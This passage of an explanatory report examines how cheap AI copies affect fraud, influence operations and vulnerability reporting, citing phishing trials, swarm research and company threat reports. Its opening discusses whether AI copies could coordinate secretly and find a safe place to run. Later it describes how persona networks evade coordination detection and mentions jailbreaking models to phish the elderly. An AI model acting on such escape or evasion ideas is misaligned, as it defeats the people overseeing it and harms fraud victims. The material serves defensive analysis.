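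The discussion experiment by Fortuna and Bertalanič is at most weak evidence that copies could coordinate. Copies that could see each other's answers quickly came to agree, but agreeing on an estimate is far easier than keeping a secret plan going across several companies. Karnofsky supports the fourth and fifth premises mainly with analogies and invented scenarios, and his critics also rely mostly on these. Whether AIs could find a safe place to run depends on how secure particular data centres are and how quickly their owners would be willing to switch them off.

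Less ambitious harms don't require all five premises. A criminal who runs a thousand copies of a model supplies the hostile aim and coordinates the copies, so the copies only have to be numerous and good enough at the work.

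## Fraud

Human-level AI that runs in many copies is well suited to fraud. People already commit fraud for a living, so an AI needs only their level of ability, and its copies can easily work on different victims. Nobody inside the operation wants to stop the fraud, so oversight falls to banks, email providers, online platforms and the people who receive the messages.

### When an attempt pays

Most attempts at fraud fail. An attempt is still worth making if its chance of success multiplied by its yield exceeds its cost, so

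break-even success rate = cost of an attempt / yield of a success.

Suppose a successful fraud yields $2,000. If each attempt takes two hours of labour costing $20 in total, the criminal must succeed in at least 1% of attempts to break even. If an AI agent can make the same attempt for $0.20, the break-even rate falls to 0.01%, or one in 10,000.

Suppose a million people each have a 0.1% chance of falling for the fraud. Approaching them all by hand would cost $20 million and bring in $2 million, so criminals would have no reason to try. Agents could do it for $200,000, leaving a profit of $1.8 million. The thousand victims had been safe only because people so hard to fool weren't worth two hours each of a criminal's time. People with little money lose their protection too. At a 1% success rate, a criminal who spends $20 on each attempt must take $2,000 from each victim to break even, but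 one who spends $0.20 needs only $20.

Phishing messages trick people into opening a harmful link, giving away a password or sending money, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. In *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025), the security researcher Carlini points out that tailoring used to take hours or days per person, so it was profitable only against valuable targets. Fraud was also limited because most people don't want to cheat the elderly out of their savings. AI models refuse some requests, but a good phishing email may differ from an honest one only in the sender's intentions, which the model can't tell.

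### Trials on real inboxes

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested spear phishing on 101 people, recruited mainly around universities. Participants expected targeted marketing emails but didn't know that the researchers would record whether they clicked a link. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups, each sent a different kind of email. The share of people who clicked was 12% for ordinary spam, 54% for an email written by human experts, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails that a person could correct.

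The automated system searched the web for each person, then wrote a profile and a matching email. Its profiles were accurate and useful in 88% of cases. The researchers took about 34 minutes per person to do the same work by hand, while the AI cost about four cents per person.

To estimate profits, Heiding and colleagues assumed that a victim loses $136 and that 2.35% of clicks lead to a loss, a rate they took from legitimate marketing. They allowed half an hour of labour for an expert's email and one minute for an automated one. Those figures give the following break-even rates.

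| Who writes the email | Estimated share of emails that bring in money | Break-even share at US wages | Break-even share at Russian wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 1.3% | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Automated AI | 1.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

On these assumptions, the expert loses money even at Russian wages, while the AI, with the same success rate, makes money at either wage. But building the system would cost about $16,000, so at Russian wages a criminal would need around 10,000 targets to recover the investment. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), reports the same click rates and estimates that AI makes large campaigns up to 50 times more profitable.

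The trial's matching 54% rates are weaker evidence of parity than they appear. Each group had only about 25 people, so the true rates could easily differ by 20 percentage points. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI tailored each email to its recipient.

Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger field test with a fairer comparison in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*. They sent emails to about 7,700 university staff as part of the university's security training. About 4% of recipients clicked on generic emails and 10.0% on AI-personalised ones. The rate was 24.2% for 100 personal emails on which a phishing researcher spent seven minutes each. The team used small open models and thought that stronger ones would do better. All the staff had been warned that a phishing exercise was coming, which probably lowered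 every rate.

The AI's emails were less effective individually than the researcher's, but they drew far more clicks in total. The 3,310 AI emails cost about $0.03 each, or roughly $100 in all, and produced 330 clicks. The researcher worked for nearly 12 hours and got 24 clicks. A criminal who can send enough messages doesn't need an AI that writes as well as a person.

Clicking a link in a phishing email doesn't necessarily lead to a loss, and university staff aren't typical fraud victims. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) tested AI-written phishing emails on 108 older volunteers and deceived 11% of them.

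### Long conversations and cloned voices

Some of the most damaging frauds take weeks. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger builds an online relationship with the victim and then recommends a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 people who had worked in such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level scammers whom traffickers had forced into the work. In one division, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and win their trust by text. Workers dropped anyone who seemed poor, sceptical or slow to reply, because long conversations took too much labour to spend on unlikely victims. If AI can do that labour, criminals have less reason to drop these people.

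Gressel and colleagues also tested whether an AI could win trust over a week. They told 22 participants they would chat with two people, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. Ten participants (46%) did so for the AI and four (18%) for the human. The human partners were university staff with six hours' training, and the two partners recommended different apps. With so few participants, the result shows that an AI can keep up such a relationship, but not that it would do better than an experienced criminal.

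The interviews also show why AI hadn't yet replaced the workers. Interviewees who discussed AI said they routinely used ChatGPT to translate messages and draft replies, but forced labour still cost less than full automation. Senior staff also handled the final stage, when the victim hands over money. An operation that automated only the earlier stages might win the trust of ten times as many people but have too few senior staff to take money from them all.

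Voices used to be harder to fake than text. *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024) describes two listening tests. In one, participants heard two recordings and judged whether the same person was speaking, without knowing that some voices were AI copies. In the other, they judged whether a single recording was real or AI-generated. The results showed that people are bad at detecting cloned voices. Someone who gets a phone call in a relative's cloned voice has a harder task than these listeners, because the caller claims to be in trouble and wants money immediately.

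### How much of the loss comes from AI

Americans reported losing $20.9 billion to internet crime in 2025, 26% more than the year before, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The FBI classed 22,364 of about a million complaints (2%) as related to AI, with losses of $893 million (4% of the total). Investment fraud made up 71% of the AI-related losses, while fake calls or messages from a relative in distress accounted for just over $5 million.

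These figures are a poor measure of how much fraud AI causes. The FBI counts a complaint as AI-related if it contains a reference to AI. The total could therefore include people who lost money to a fake AI company even if the fraudster used no AI, and it leaves out victims who never suspected they were chatting with an AI. The FBI thinks that many victims of investment fraud don't realise how far AI was involved. It also didn't record the category in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to examine.

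beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) reports that the Consumer Federation of America estimated the true cost of online crime in 2025 at $148 billion, including $6.3 billion from fraud that used AI. Both numbers are about seven times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have scaled up the reported losses to account for victims who don't file complaints. The larger estimate adds no new evidence about AI's share, and it is still uncertain which complaints really involve AI.

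Losses grew from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before AI could have contributed much, since ChatGPT appeared only at the end of 2022. The break-even calculation is a good reason to expect AI to increase fraud, but we can't yet tell from the official statistics by how much.

### Checks that relied on scarce effort

Several common checks worked because deceiving someone took a skilled person's time. An employee could rely on recognising the director's voice, and a grandmother her grandson's, because few criminals could imitate a particular person. Voice cloning removes that protection, and a face on a video call is no longer much more reliable than a voice. Most of the insiders who discussed AI with Gressel and colleagues described short "verification" calls with a swapped face as routine.

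Calling back a supposed supplier used to catch fraudsters who had nobody to answer convincingly. An AI agent can answer at any hour, and copies of it can answer thousands of calls at once. A call-back still works if the employee uses a number the company already had on file, because the check then doesn't depend on how genuine the caller sounds.

Manual identity checks are also vulnerable to high volume. A bank employee who compares customers' faces with their passports may have to examine hundreds of applications from one criminal, each with different documents, and the criminal needs only one to pass.

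Email filters often look for text from known scams, which fails when every recipient gets a different message. In a test by Czybik and colleagues, a university's commercial filter flagged just one of 3,949 emails. AI may make better filters. In a 2024 study by Heiding and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet detected 97% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of 18 legitimate ones. But 18 is far too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. A filter that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate emails, a rate too high for daily use, would still have a 40% chance of passing that test. Romance-baiting scams give filters even less evidence, because each message is friendly and harmless by itself. Three widely used safety filters detected none of the scam conversations that Gressel and colleagues gave them.

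Czybik and colleagues recommend limiting what a criminal can do after someone clicks on a phishing link. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where some of them work, advises organisations to assume that personalised phishing will eventually compromise some accounts. Delays and limits on payments serve the same purpose, and can work even if the victim is completely deceived.

A bank that holds a large payment to a new recipient for a day gives the customer, or a relative, time to reconsider. This should work well against a fake emergency, which depends on haste, but much less well against a scammer the victim has trusted for months. The delay also has to come before the money leaves the bank. More than half of the losses reported to the FBI involved cryptocurrency, and a bank can't recall a cryptocurrency payment.

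Limits on customers' payments protect their savings but do little to deter the fraudster. In the earlier example, capping the loss at $500 instead of $2,000 raises the agent's break-even success rate from 0.01% to 0.04%. Raising it to the old 1% would take a cap of $20, which customers would not accept.

Limits on the fraudster's own accounts can do much more, because accounts are scarcer than messages. The scam operations that Gressel and colleagues studied often paid $70 to $100 for an identity to open a profile with. Suppose an identity costs $100 and the platform closes the account after 50 approaches. Each $0.20 attempt then costs $2.20, and the break-even rate rises elevenfold to 0.11%. If the platform closes the account after five approaches, each attempt costs $20.20 and the rate is back at 1%. These limits work only while identities stay expensive, so platforms still need identity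 checks that AI can't cheaply pass.

### Deezer and 90,000 tracks a day

The music streaming service Deezer receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day (Wendel, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*, 2026). On peak days they make up more than half of all new tracks. Deezer believes people upload them mainly to commit fraud, by artificially inflating the number of plays to collect royalties. AI tracks account for only 1 to 3% of streams, and up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI music makes up less than half a percent of all streams.

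In a survey of 9,000 people commissioned by Deezer, 97% couldn't tell AI songs from human ones. Deezer instead uses software that looks for traces AI music generators leave in the sound. It labels the tracks it detects and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists. It also refuses to pay royalties on any manipulated streams it detects. Uploaders can still add as many tracks as before, but few people will come across them.

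This hasn't discouraged uploaders. Deezer was receiving nearly 30,000 AI tracks a day in August 2025 (Michigan Public, 2025) and about 75,000 by April 2026 (Music Business Worldwide, *75,000 AI-generated tracks now flood Deezer daily*). When a track costs almost nothing to make, even a tiny chance of payment may make it worth uploading, and the same track may earn money on other services.

The low share of streams may not be entirely due to Deezer, since listeners might have ignored most of these tracks anyway. The detector also recognises only music from certain generators, and Michigan Public notes that uploaders can get around it. Deezer's figures omit AI tracks that escape detection, and the company has a reason to present the detector favourably because it sells the technology. Few defenders against fraud have Deezer's advantage of controlling the uploads, the recommendations and the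 payments. In a romance-baiting scam, for example, the first message may arrive through a dating site, the conversation may continue on a messaging app, and the money may leave through a bank that has seen neither.

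## Influence operations

An influence operation tries to change what people believe, say or do while hiding who is behind it. Its targets may never find out that they were deceived, and they don't have to send money, so banks can't stop the operation by holding a payment. Before AI, a large operation needed a large staff. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency had a team of 400 producing almost 1,000 items a week at its height around the 2016 US election, which works out to about two and a half items per person.

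Human-level AI could do most of the work of an influence operation. An operator could use the extra labour to publish more messages, to tailor each message to its reader, or to run many personas (invented people with their own names, photos and histories) who seem to have reached the same opinion independently.

### Publishing more

Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied a Russian-linked operation that switched to AI partway through. Its website, DC Weekly, posed as a US news outlet and published ordinary news to make planted stories look respectable, such as a false report that Ukraine's president had bought luxury yachts. At first the operators copied articles from other sites and replaced the original outlet's name with their own. On 20 September 2023 they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles instead. The researchers could date the change because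 the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including one explaining that an article favoured Republicans as requested.

After switching to AI, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in its busier period before the switch, and it covered a wider range of topics. Its operators had previously needed articles that already had the slant they wanted, but with AI they could add a slant to mainstream news or translate Russian state media.

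To find out whether quality had suffered, Wack and colleagues surveyed 880 American adults using 20 articles about the war in Ukraine, ten from before the switch and ten from after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference wasn't statistically significant, and readers found the website equally credible in both periods.

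AI may not explain the whole increase, because the operation may have changed in other ways at the same time. On the other hand, DC Weekly had been copying and pasting articles, which was already very cheap, so an operation that had been paying people to write original articles might gain much more. The study doesn't show how many people read the extra articles.

### Fitting the message to the reader

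Tailoring arguments to each voter, a common worry, made models only slightly more persuasive in the largest experiment on political persuasion by AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a given position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

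The average conversation moved opinion by 9.4 points. Giving the model personal information, such as the participant's age, politics and reasons for their view, added only 0.43 points on average, and no method of personalisation added more than one point. Telling the model to focus on facts and evidence raised the effect more, from 8.3 points under a basic instruction to 10.6.

The models' factual claims were often wrong. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The errors don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims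 but was no more persuasive. Accuracy may fall because a model that makes 22 claims in a conversation instead of six runs out of true ones.

Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written, and between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking remained a month later. Large numbers of copies matter here because conversations take so much labour. The average one lasted nine minutes, so a million of them would take 75 full-time canvassers a year (150,000 hours), while copies of an AI could hold them all in an afternoon.

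A million voters would still have to spend nine minutes each talking with the AI. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants, and they doubt that many people would choose to have long political discussions with an AI. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI now does better than experts in written conversation. If so, AI is above human level at this task, but voters would still have to be willing to keep reading.

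### A crowd that seems to agree

Faking a crowd takes much less persuasive skill. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a local official took a bribe. Someone in a neighbourhood group says it happened, and the reader assumes people are twice as likely to say this if it is true. The reader should raise the estimate to 33%. If five people say so independently, it should rise to 89%. But if one operator wrote all five comments, they provide no more evidence than one, and a reader who treats them as independent will reach 89% when the estimate should be 33%.

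Each of the five comments can be as simple as "My cousin works there and everyone knows", because the reader is swayed by how many people seem to agree. Counting the comments as separate people is the same mistake as treating copies of one model as independent checkers, except that here the operator wants the reader to make it.

People are also more likely to believe a statement they have seen several times, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* describes older "CopyPasta" campaigns that exploited this effect by posting the same message repeatedly. Readers and platforms can easily spot identical messages, but AI can word each one differently.

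Influence operations were already using language models in 2024. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) identified at least 686 accounts on X that used them to reply to real users' posts about US elections. The accounts posed as conservatives and opposed some Republican candidates in primaries and Democrats in general elections.

### The argument about AI swarms

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known warning about fake crowds. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision, and can work across several platforms. Its argument combines researchers' observations with predictions about what operators will do next.

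| Step in the argument | Observed | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Human labour limited earlier operations | In 2016, 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the Internet Research Agency's content there, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout | AI will overcome the limits on cost and speed |
| AI makes convincing political content cheap | AI has changed people's beliefs in experiments, and AI fakes appeared in several countries' 2024 elections | Campaigns will become continuous instead of sporadic |
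| One operator can direct thousands of personas | Researchers have built groups of agents with memory and planning | Swarms will join communities, evade detection and test millions of variations |
| Fake agreement changes opinion | People adjust their views to match their peers' | Swarms will make a view seem popular among rival groups at once |
| Democracy suffers | A pro-Kremlin network of websites seems designed to get its articles into AI training data | Harassment will silence critics, and people will lose trust in elections and courts |

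Schroeder and colleagues call the harms "conditional claims" that depend partly on whether platforms keep rewarding coordinated content. Part of the third step has since happened. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Istanbul technology company that used Claude to build a commercial platform for manipulating elections in Malaysia. The platform ran about a thousand fake accounts on X and used census data and millions of voter records to target all 222 parliamentary constituencies. It was a business tool with a dashboard, though, and people still directed it.

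The weakest part of the argument is its explanation of why Russia's Internet Research Agency had little effect in 2016. If the agency failed because it couldn't write and test enough posts, AI solves its problem. But more posts may achieve very little if it failed because hardly anyone outside a small group of users saw its posts, or because those who did had already made up their minds.

### Attention is scarcer than text

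Sceptics favour the second explanation. They argue that writing was never the hard part of an influence operation. Someone who looks at 200 posts a day will still look at 200 if propagandists write a hundred times as much, and the platform's ranking system and the people that reader follows will still determine most of what they see.

The elections of 2024 support the sceptics. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence and concluded that the large effects people had predicted from generative AI didn't happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. There were real incidents, such as the calls to up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote. But the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

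Most of the campaigns that AI companies have exposed also reached few people. Investigators often rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from Category One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Category Six. Anthropic's September 2026 report covers nine influence operations, including one in which a French advertising agency ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 accounts that commented on their stories. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, sometimes rewriting one story with opposite slants for different audiences. Most of the articles drew little visible response, and Anthropic rated both this operation and the Malaysian one Category Two.

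The operations in Anthropic's report that reached the most real people did so through state media. One of these reached Category Four. It used Claude to help produce daily programmes for a radio station in the Central African Republic, and its advantage over the French agency was that it had a transmitter to broadcast them.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a fake think tank with an impressive list of supposed experts. Investigators checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT mainly for posts promoting the think tank's site. These posts typically got few views, although some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. OpenAI rated the campaign at the low end of Category Three.

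These cases are a biased sample. AI companies catch operators who use their products, often before the operators can build an audience, and a fake crowd that works well may never appear in a report. But Anthropic says it chose its most notable cases, and it would be surprising if those were all less successful than the rest.

Low average engagement can also hide a success. *A Russian fake news ring was struggling. Then it targeted USAID* (Oremus and Jiménez, 2025) describes an analysis of 135 posts by a pro-Russian campaign called Operation Overload. Bots did most of the sharing for 134 of them. The other, a fake video about the US aid agency, spread widely after Elon Musk reposted it. As with fraud, attempts that take little effort can be worth making even if nearly all of them fail. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* reports that the campaign made 587 items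 in eight months, most of them with AI. If one in 135 spread widely, about four of those items would succeed. However, the one post that succeeded in the analysis needed a repost from someone with a huge audience.

The people running an influence operation may not be trying to change minds. In *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026), Linvill and Warren discuss their study of 11 false stories about President Zelenskyy that a Russian campaign spread between 2023 and 2025. The stories contained unusual details, such as a shopping trip to Cartier, so the researchers could count the posts on X that mentioned both Zelenskyy and the detail. In the week after a story appeared, it made up an average of about 8% of all discussion of Zelenskyy.

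That share is large, but the count presumably includes people who mocked or corrected the story, and the researchers chose stories that were already well documented. The study also supports the sceptics' view of distribution, because the campaign relied on social media influencers to introduce its stories to receptive communities. AI personas could try to recruit such influencers. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators who invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer's criticism of the United States.

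### The 2026 midterms

AI was much more visible in the US midterm elections of November 2026 than it had been two years earlier, but much of it was in ordinary advertising. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by October the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated ads worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the whole 2024 cycle. The 2026 ads averaged more than $620,000 each. Since AI makes ads cheap to produce, most of that money presumably went to distribution.

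There is less evidence of covert campaigns. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) reported in mid-October that all three countries were active online around the election and had used AI to plan propaganda campaigns abroad. It wasn't clear whether they were using the same tactics on the midterms.

One incident suggests that influence operations could use chatbots to get around the shortage of attention. On 20 October a fake video, probably made with AI and linked to Russia, accused the Texas Senate candidate James Talarico of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools then repeated its false claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Someone who asks a chatbot about a candidate is already paying attention and probably expects a neutral answer. Many people also ask the same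 few models, so one planted story could mislead a lot of them without any fake personas.

These reports all appeared before election day, so they can't show whether covert AI campaigns changed any votes.

### Judging accounts instead of posts

Social media platforms do most of the oversight of influence operations, and they can't do it well by judging one post at a time. An operator whose post is blocked can reword it until a version gets through, as the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen pointed out. Many posts also contain nothing that would justify blocking them. A complaint about electricity prices is a legitimate opinion when a customer writes it but deceptive when it comes from one of a thousand accounts run by a foreign government.

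Platforms therefore look for coordination, meaning accounts that behave more alike than independent people would. Suppose two unrelated accounts have a 1% chance of sharing the same link within a minute of each other on any given day. The chance that they do so five days in a row is one in ten billion, but a million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so around 50 unrelated pairs would match by coincidence. Requiring seven days in a row would almost eliminate these coincidences but give the operation two more days. Real people also aren't fully independent. Fans of a band or members of a protest group may share the same link within minutes because a friend sent it to all of them.

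Careless operators are still easy to catch. Anthropic noticed the French agency's network when its sites published nearly identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The agency had also created most of its commenting accounts in the same two months and hosted all 70 sites together.

A careful operator could have each copy post at different times, in its own style and mostly about unrelated topics. This camouflage used to be expensive because people had to write the extra posts. If a persona writes 19 posts about football for every political one, a human-run operation needs 20 times the labour. If an AI post costs a tenth of a cent, all 20 posts cost two cents. The Malaysian platform already included a "warm-up" period in which new accounts behaved normally before the operation used them. Schroeder and colleagues expect operators to go further and train swarms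 to imitate the statistical patterns of real grassroots movements.

A reviewer who reads everything one account has written may conclude that it belongs to an ordinary user, because the AI copy running it has behaved like one. The overseer has to find hidden links between accounts, such as shared servers, payment details or a customer account with an AI company. AI companies can sometimes see an operation while its owner is still building it. The French agency's 70 newsrooms all led back to one Claude user.

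That view disappears if the operator runs an open model on its own computers. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open model that can run on a laptop and had a second model choose the best of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. The small model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. A model needs even less ability to run personas that only have to agree with one another.

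Platforms may also be reluctant to look hard for fake accounts. Schroeder and colleagues point out that these accounts inflate the activity figures that bring in advertising money, and that a mistaken accusation can silence a real person. They want platforms to monitor continuously for coordination and let outsiders audit the results, and they suggest stronger evidence that accounts belong to real people.

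Outside scrutiny has become harder in the United States. In August 2026 X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese fake accounts, 200 of which had posted about US energy and AI policy (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). In *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, DiResta calls this X's first public takedown in years and argues that political attacks on researchers have made such campaigns harder to understand. The FBI, the State Department and the US cybersecurity agency have also cut the offices that exchanged information about foreign influence with companies (Axios, 2025, *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*). A platform sees only its own accounts and an AI company only its own customers, so without that exchange each may have part of the evidence of a campaign but fail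 to recognise it.

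## Finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as read another user's files. The software's maintainers handle reports of vulnerabilities, and even an honest, correct report written by an AI can add to a backlog that they have no time to read. Nearly all modern programs include open-source components, which anyone may read and reuse, and many of these components each depend on a few volunteers.

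### From discovery to installation

A vulnerability goes through six stages before users are safe from it. Someone finds it, then reports it to the maintainers, usually in private so that attackers don't hear of it. The maintainers confirm it is real and decide how serious it is. They write a fix, then publish it in a new release alongside an entry in the CVE catalogue, the public list of known vulnerabilities. Each user then has to install the release.

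AI has sped up the first two stages the most. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models found under 20% of the vulnerabilities in the CyberGym benchmark at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026. Agents can also submit reports. A popular open-source project used to get two or three a week, according to an estimate in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026), and some projects now get hundreds at once. Bennée's *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (2026) describes one person who filed 120 seemingly valid issues within a few minutes with QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another.

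People still have to confirm the flaws that AI finds. In an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the data-transfer program curl, quoted an example from the firm Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application produced 3,560 findings for $315, or about nine cents each. Having security engineers review them for half an hour each would have cost $128,000, or about $36 per finding.

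### Why better reports made curl's problem worse

curl is part of almost every phone, car and television, and Stenberg puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. Stenberg (2025), in *From suspicion to published curl CVE*, described a security team of seven maintainers who were getting three or four reports a week. Assessing one took anywhere from hours to several days and usually involved several of the seven.

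Many of the vulnerability reports sent to curl in 2025 were AI fabrications. Stenberg's talk includes one in which the AI had made up both the faulty function and the crash. curl paid rewards for real vulnerabilities, which gave people a reason to submit anything that might pass for one. The project stopped paying rewards on 1 February 2026.

That spring the false reports practically disappeared, and more good ones arrived. Stenberg (2026), in *High-Quality Chaos*, put the April rate at about double the 2025 rate. The team was confirming 15 to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, a share at least as high as in 2024, before AI fabrications became widespread. Ending the rewards was probably not the main cause, because maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same change.

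The better reports strained the team more than the bad ones had. A maintainer can reject a report about a nonexistent function as soon as they look for the function, but they have to read a plausible report about a real function to the end, and AI-written reports now run to hundreds of lines. Someone then has to reproduce the problem and work out whether an attacker could use it. So the team was receiving more reports and spending longer on each one. By May it was getting more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. He wrote that his wife had expressed concern about his hours for the first time, and that he was worried about his teammates.

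People often advise Stenberg to ignore AI-written reports. He replies that most of them are accurate, and that ignoring a real flaw would leave users exposed, however it was found. The project can't even dismiss minor vulnerabilities, because the CVE system has an appeals process, and someone else would then publish the entry.

In October the curl team received about ten new reports a day for several days in a row, according to Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. In response, the team asked people to post reports of low- and medium-severity flaws publicly from 26 October, so that outsiders can help assess and fix them (Stenberg 2026, *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*). Each report takes as much work as before, but more people can share it. Attackers can read the reports too, which gives them a little longer to use each flaw before a fix comes out, but Stenberg accepted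 this because the flaws are minor. The project also limited every contributor, with or without AI, to two proposed code changes at a time.

curl had meanwhile signed up for OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic's models search open-source projects for flaws. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's verdicts:

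| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

The last report had the problem backwards, and following its advice would have created the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 reports described something worth fixing, which is an impressive rate for any reviewer. Most of these were problems that no user had ever run into. Two weeks later the team still hadn't fixed 11 of them, and Stenberg was wondering whether to stay in the programme.

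### Anthropic's queue

OSS Scanner grew out of Project Glasswing, which since April 2026 has given selected organisations access to Anthropic's Mythos models to look for vulnerabilities. Anthropic publishes a running count of what its own searches of open-source software have found. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) and KIberblick's German analysis, *Glasswing* (2026), put the count on 2 November at 37,966 candidates, of which 6,009 were confirmed valid.

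| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Flagged by a model | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside reviewers | 6,376 |
| Judged valid | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The longest queue is for validating findings. Reviewers had checked 5,008 by 26 August and about 20 a day after that. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), a critical review by a security firm, records nearly 12,000 new findings between early September and early November, or more than 200 a day. Even if the models produced no more findings, reviewers would need over four years to finish at their current pace. Anthropic says it remains "bottlenecked on our human capacity" to validate findings.

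One way to shorten that queue is to send reports to maintainers unchecked, which leaves the checking to them. By October, Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 such reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026).

VulnCheck judges the project a failure. It counts 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger and another 4,866 reported to maintainers. KIberblick objects that maintainers had actually patched 629, some without replying to Anthropic, and that the ledger omits whatever Glasswing partners such as Microsoft repair in their own software. Both have a commercial interest, since VulnCheck sells vulnerability data and KIberblick runs a small scanning service. Even by KIberblick's count, maintainers had yet to patch seven of every eight flaws reported to them.

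The two also disagree about Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are valid. That figure covers only the one-sixth of findings that reviewers have checked, and it counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. Such a rate may mean little to a maintainer. About 91% of curl's 45 reports described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability.

Duplicates in the ledger rose from two to about 1,670 in two months. People who search the same code with similar models tend to find the same flaws, much as copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. VulnCheck had warned that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find the flaw first. That person could be an attacker, who can exploit it without waiting for maintainers.

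### Making the finder do the checking

GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its owner Microsoft have tried sending maintainers fewer bug reports. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 private reports for six projects.

商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the steps. A Microsoft model scanned the code, and GitHub's security staff removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed by hand that each remaining problem was real and worked out how to fix it before anyone contacted the maintainers. They spent an average of about two days on each project. If that means two days of one person's time, each report took about an hour to check. If all seven worked for both days, each report took most of one person's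 working day.

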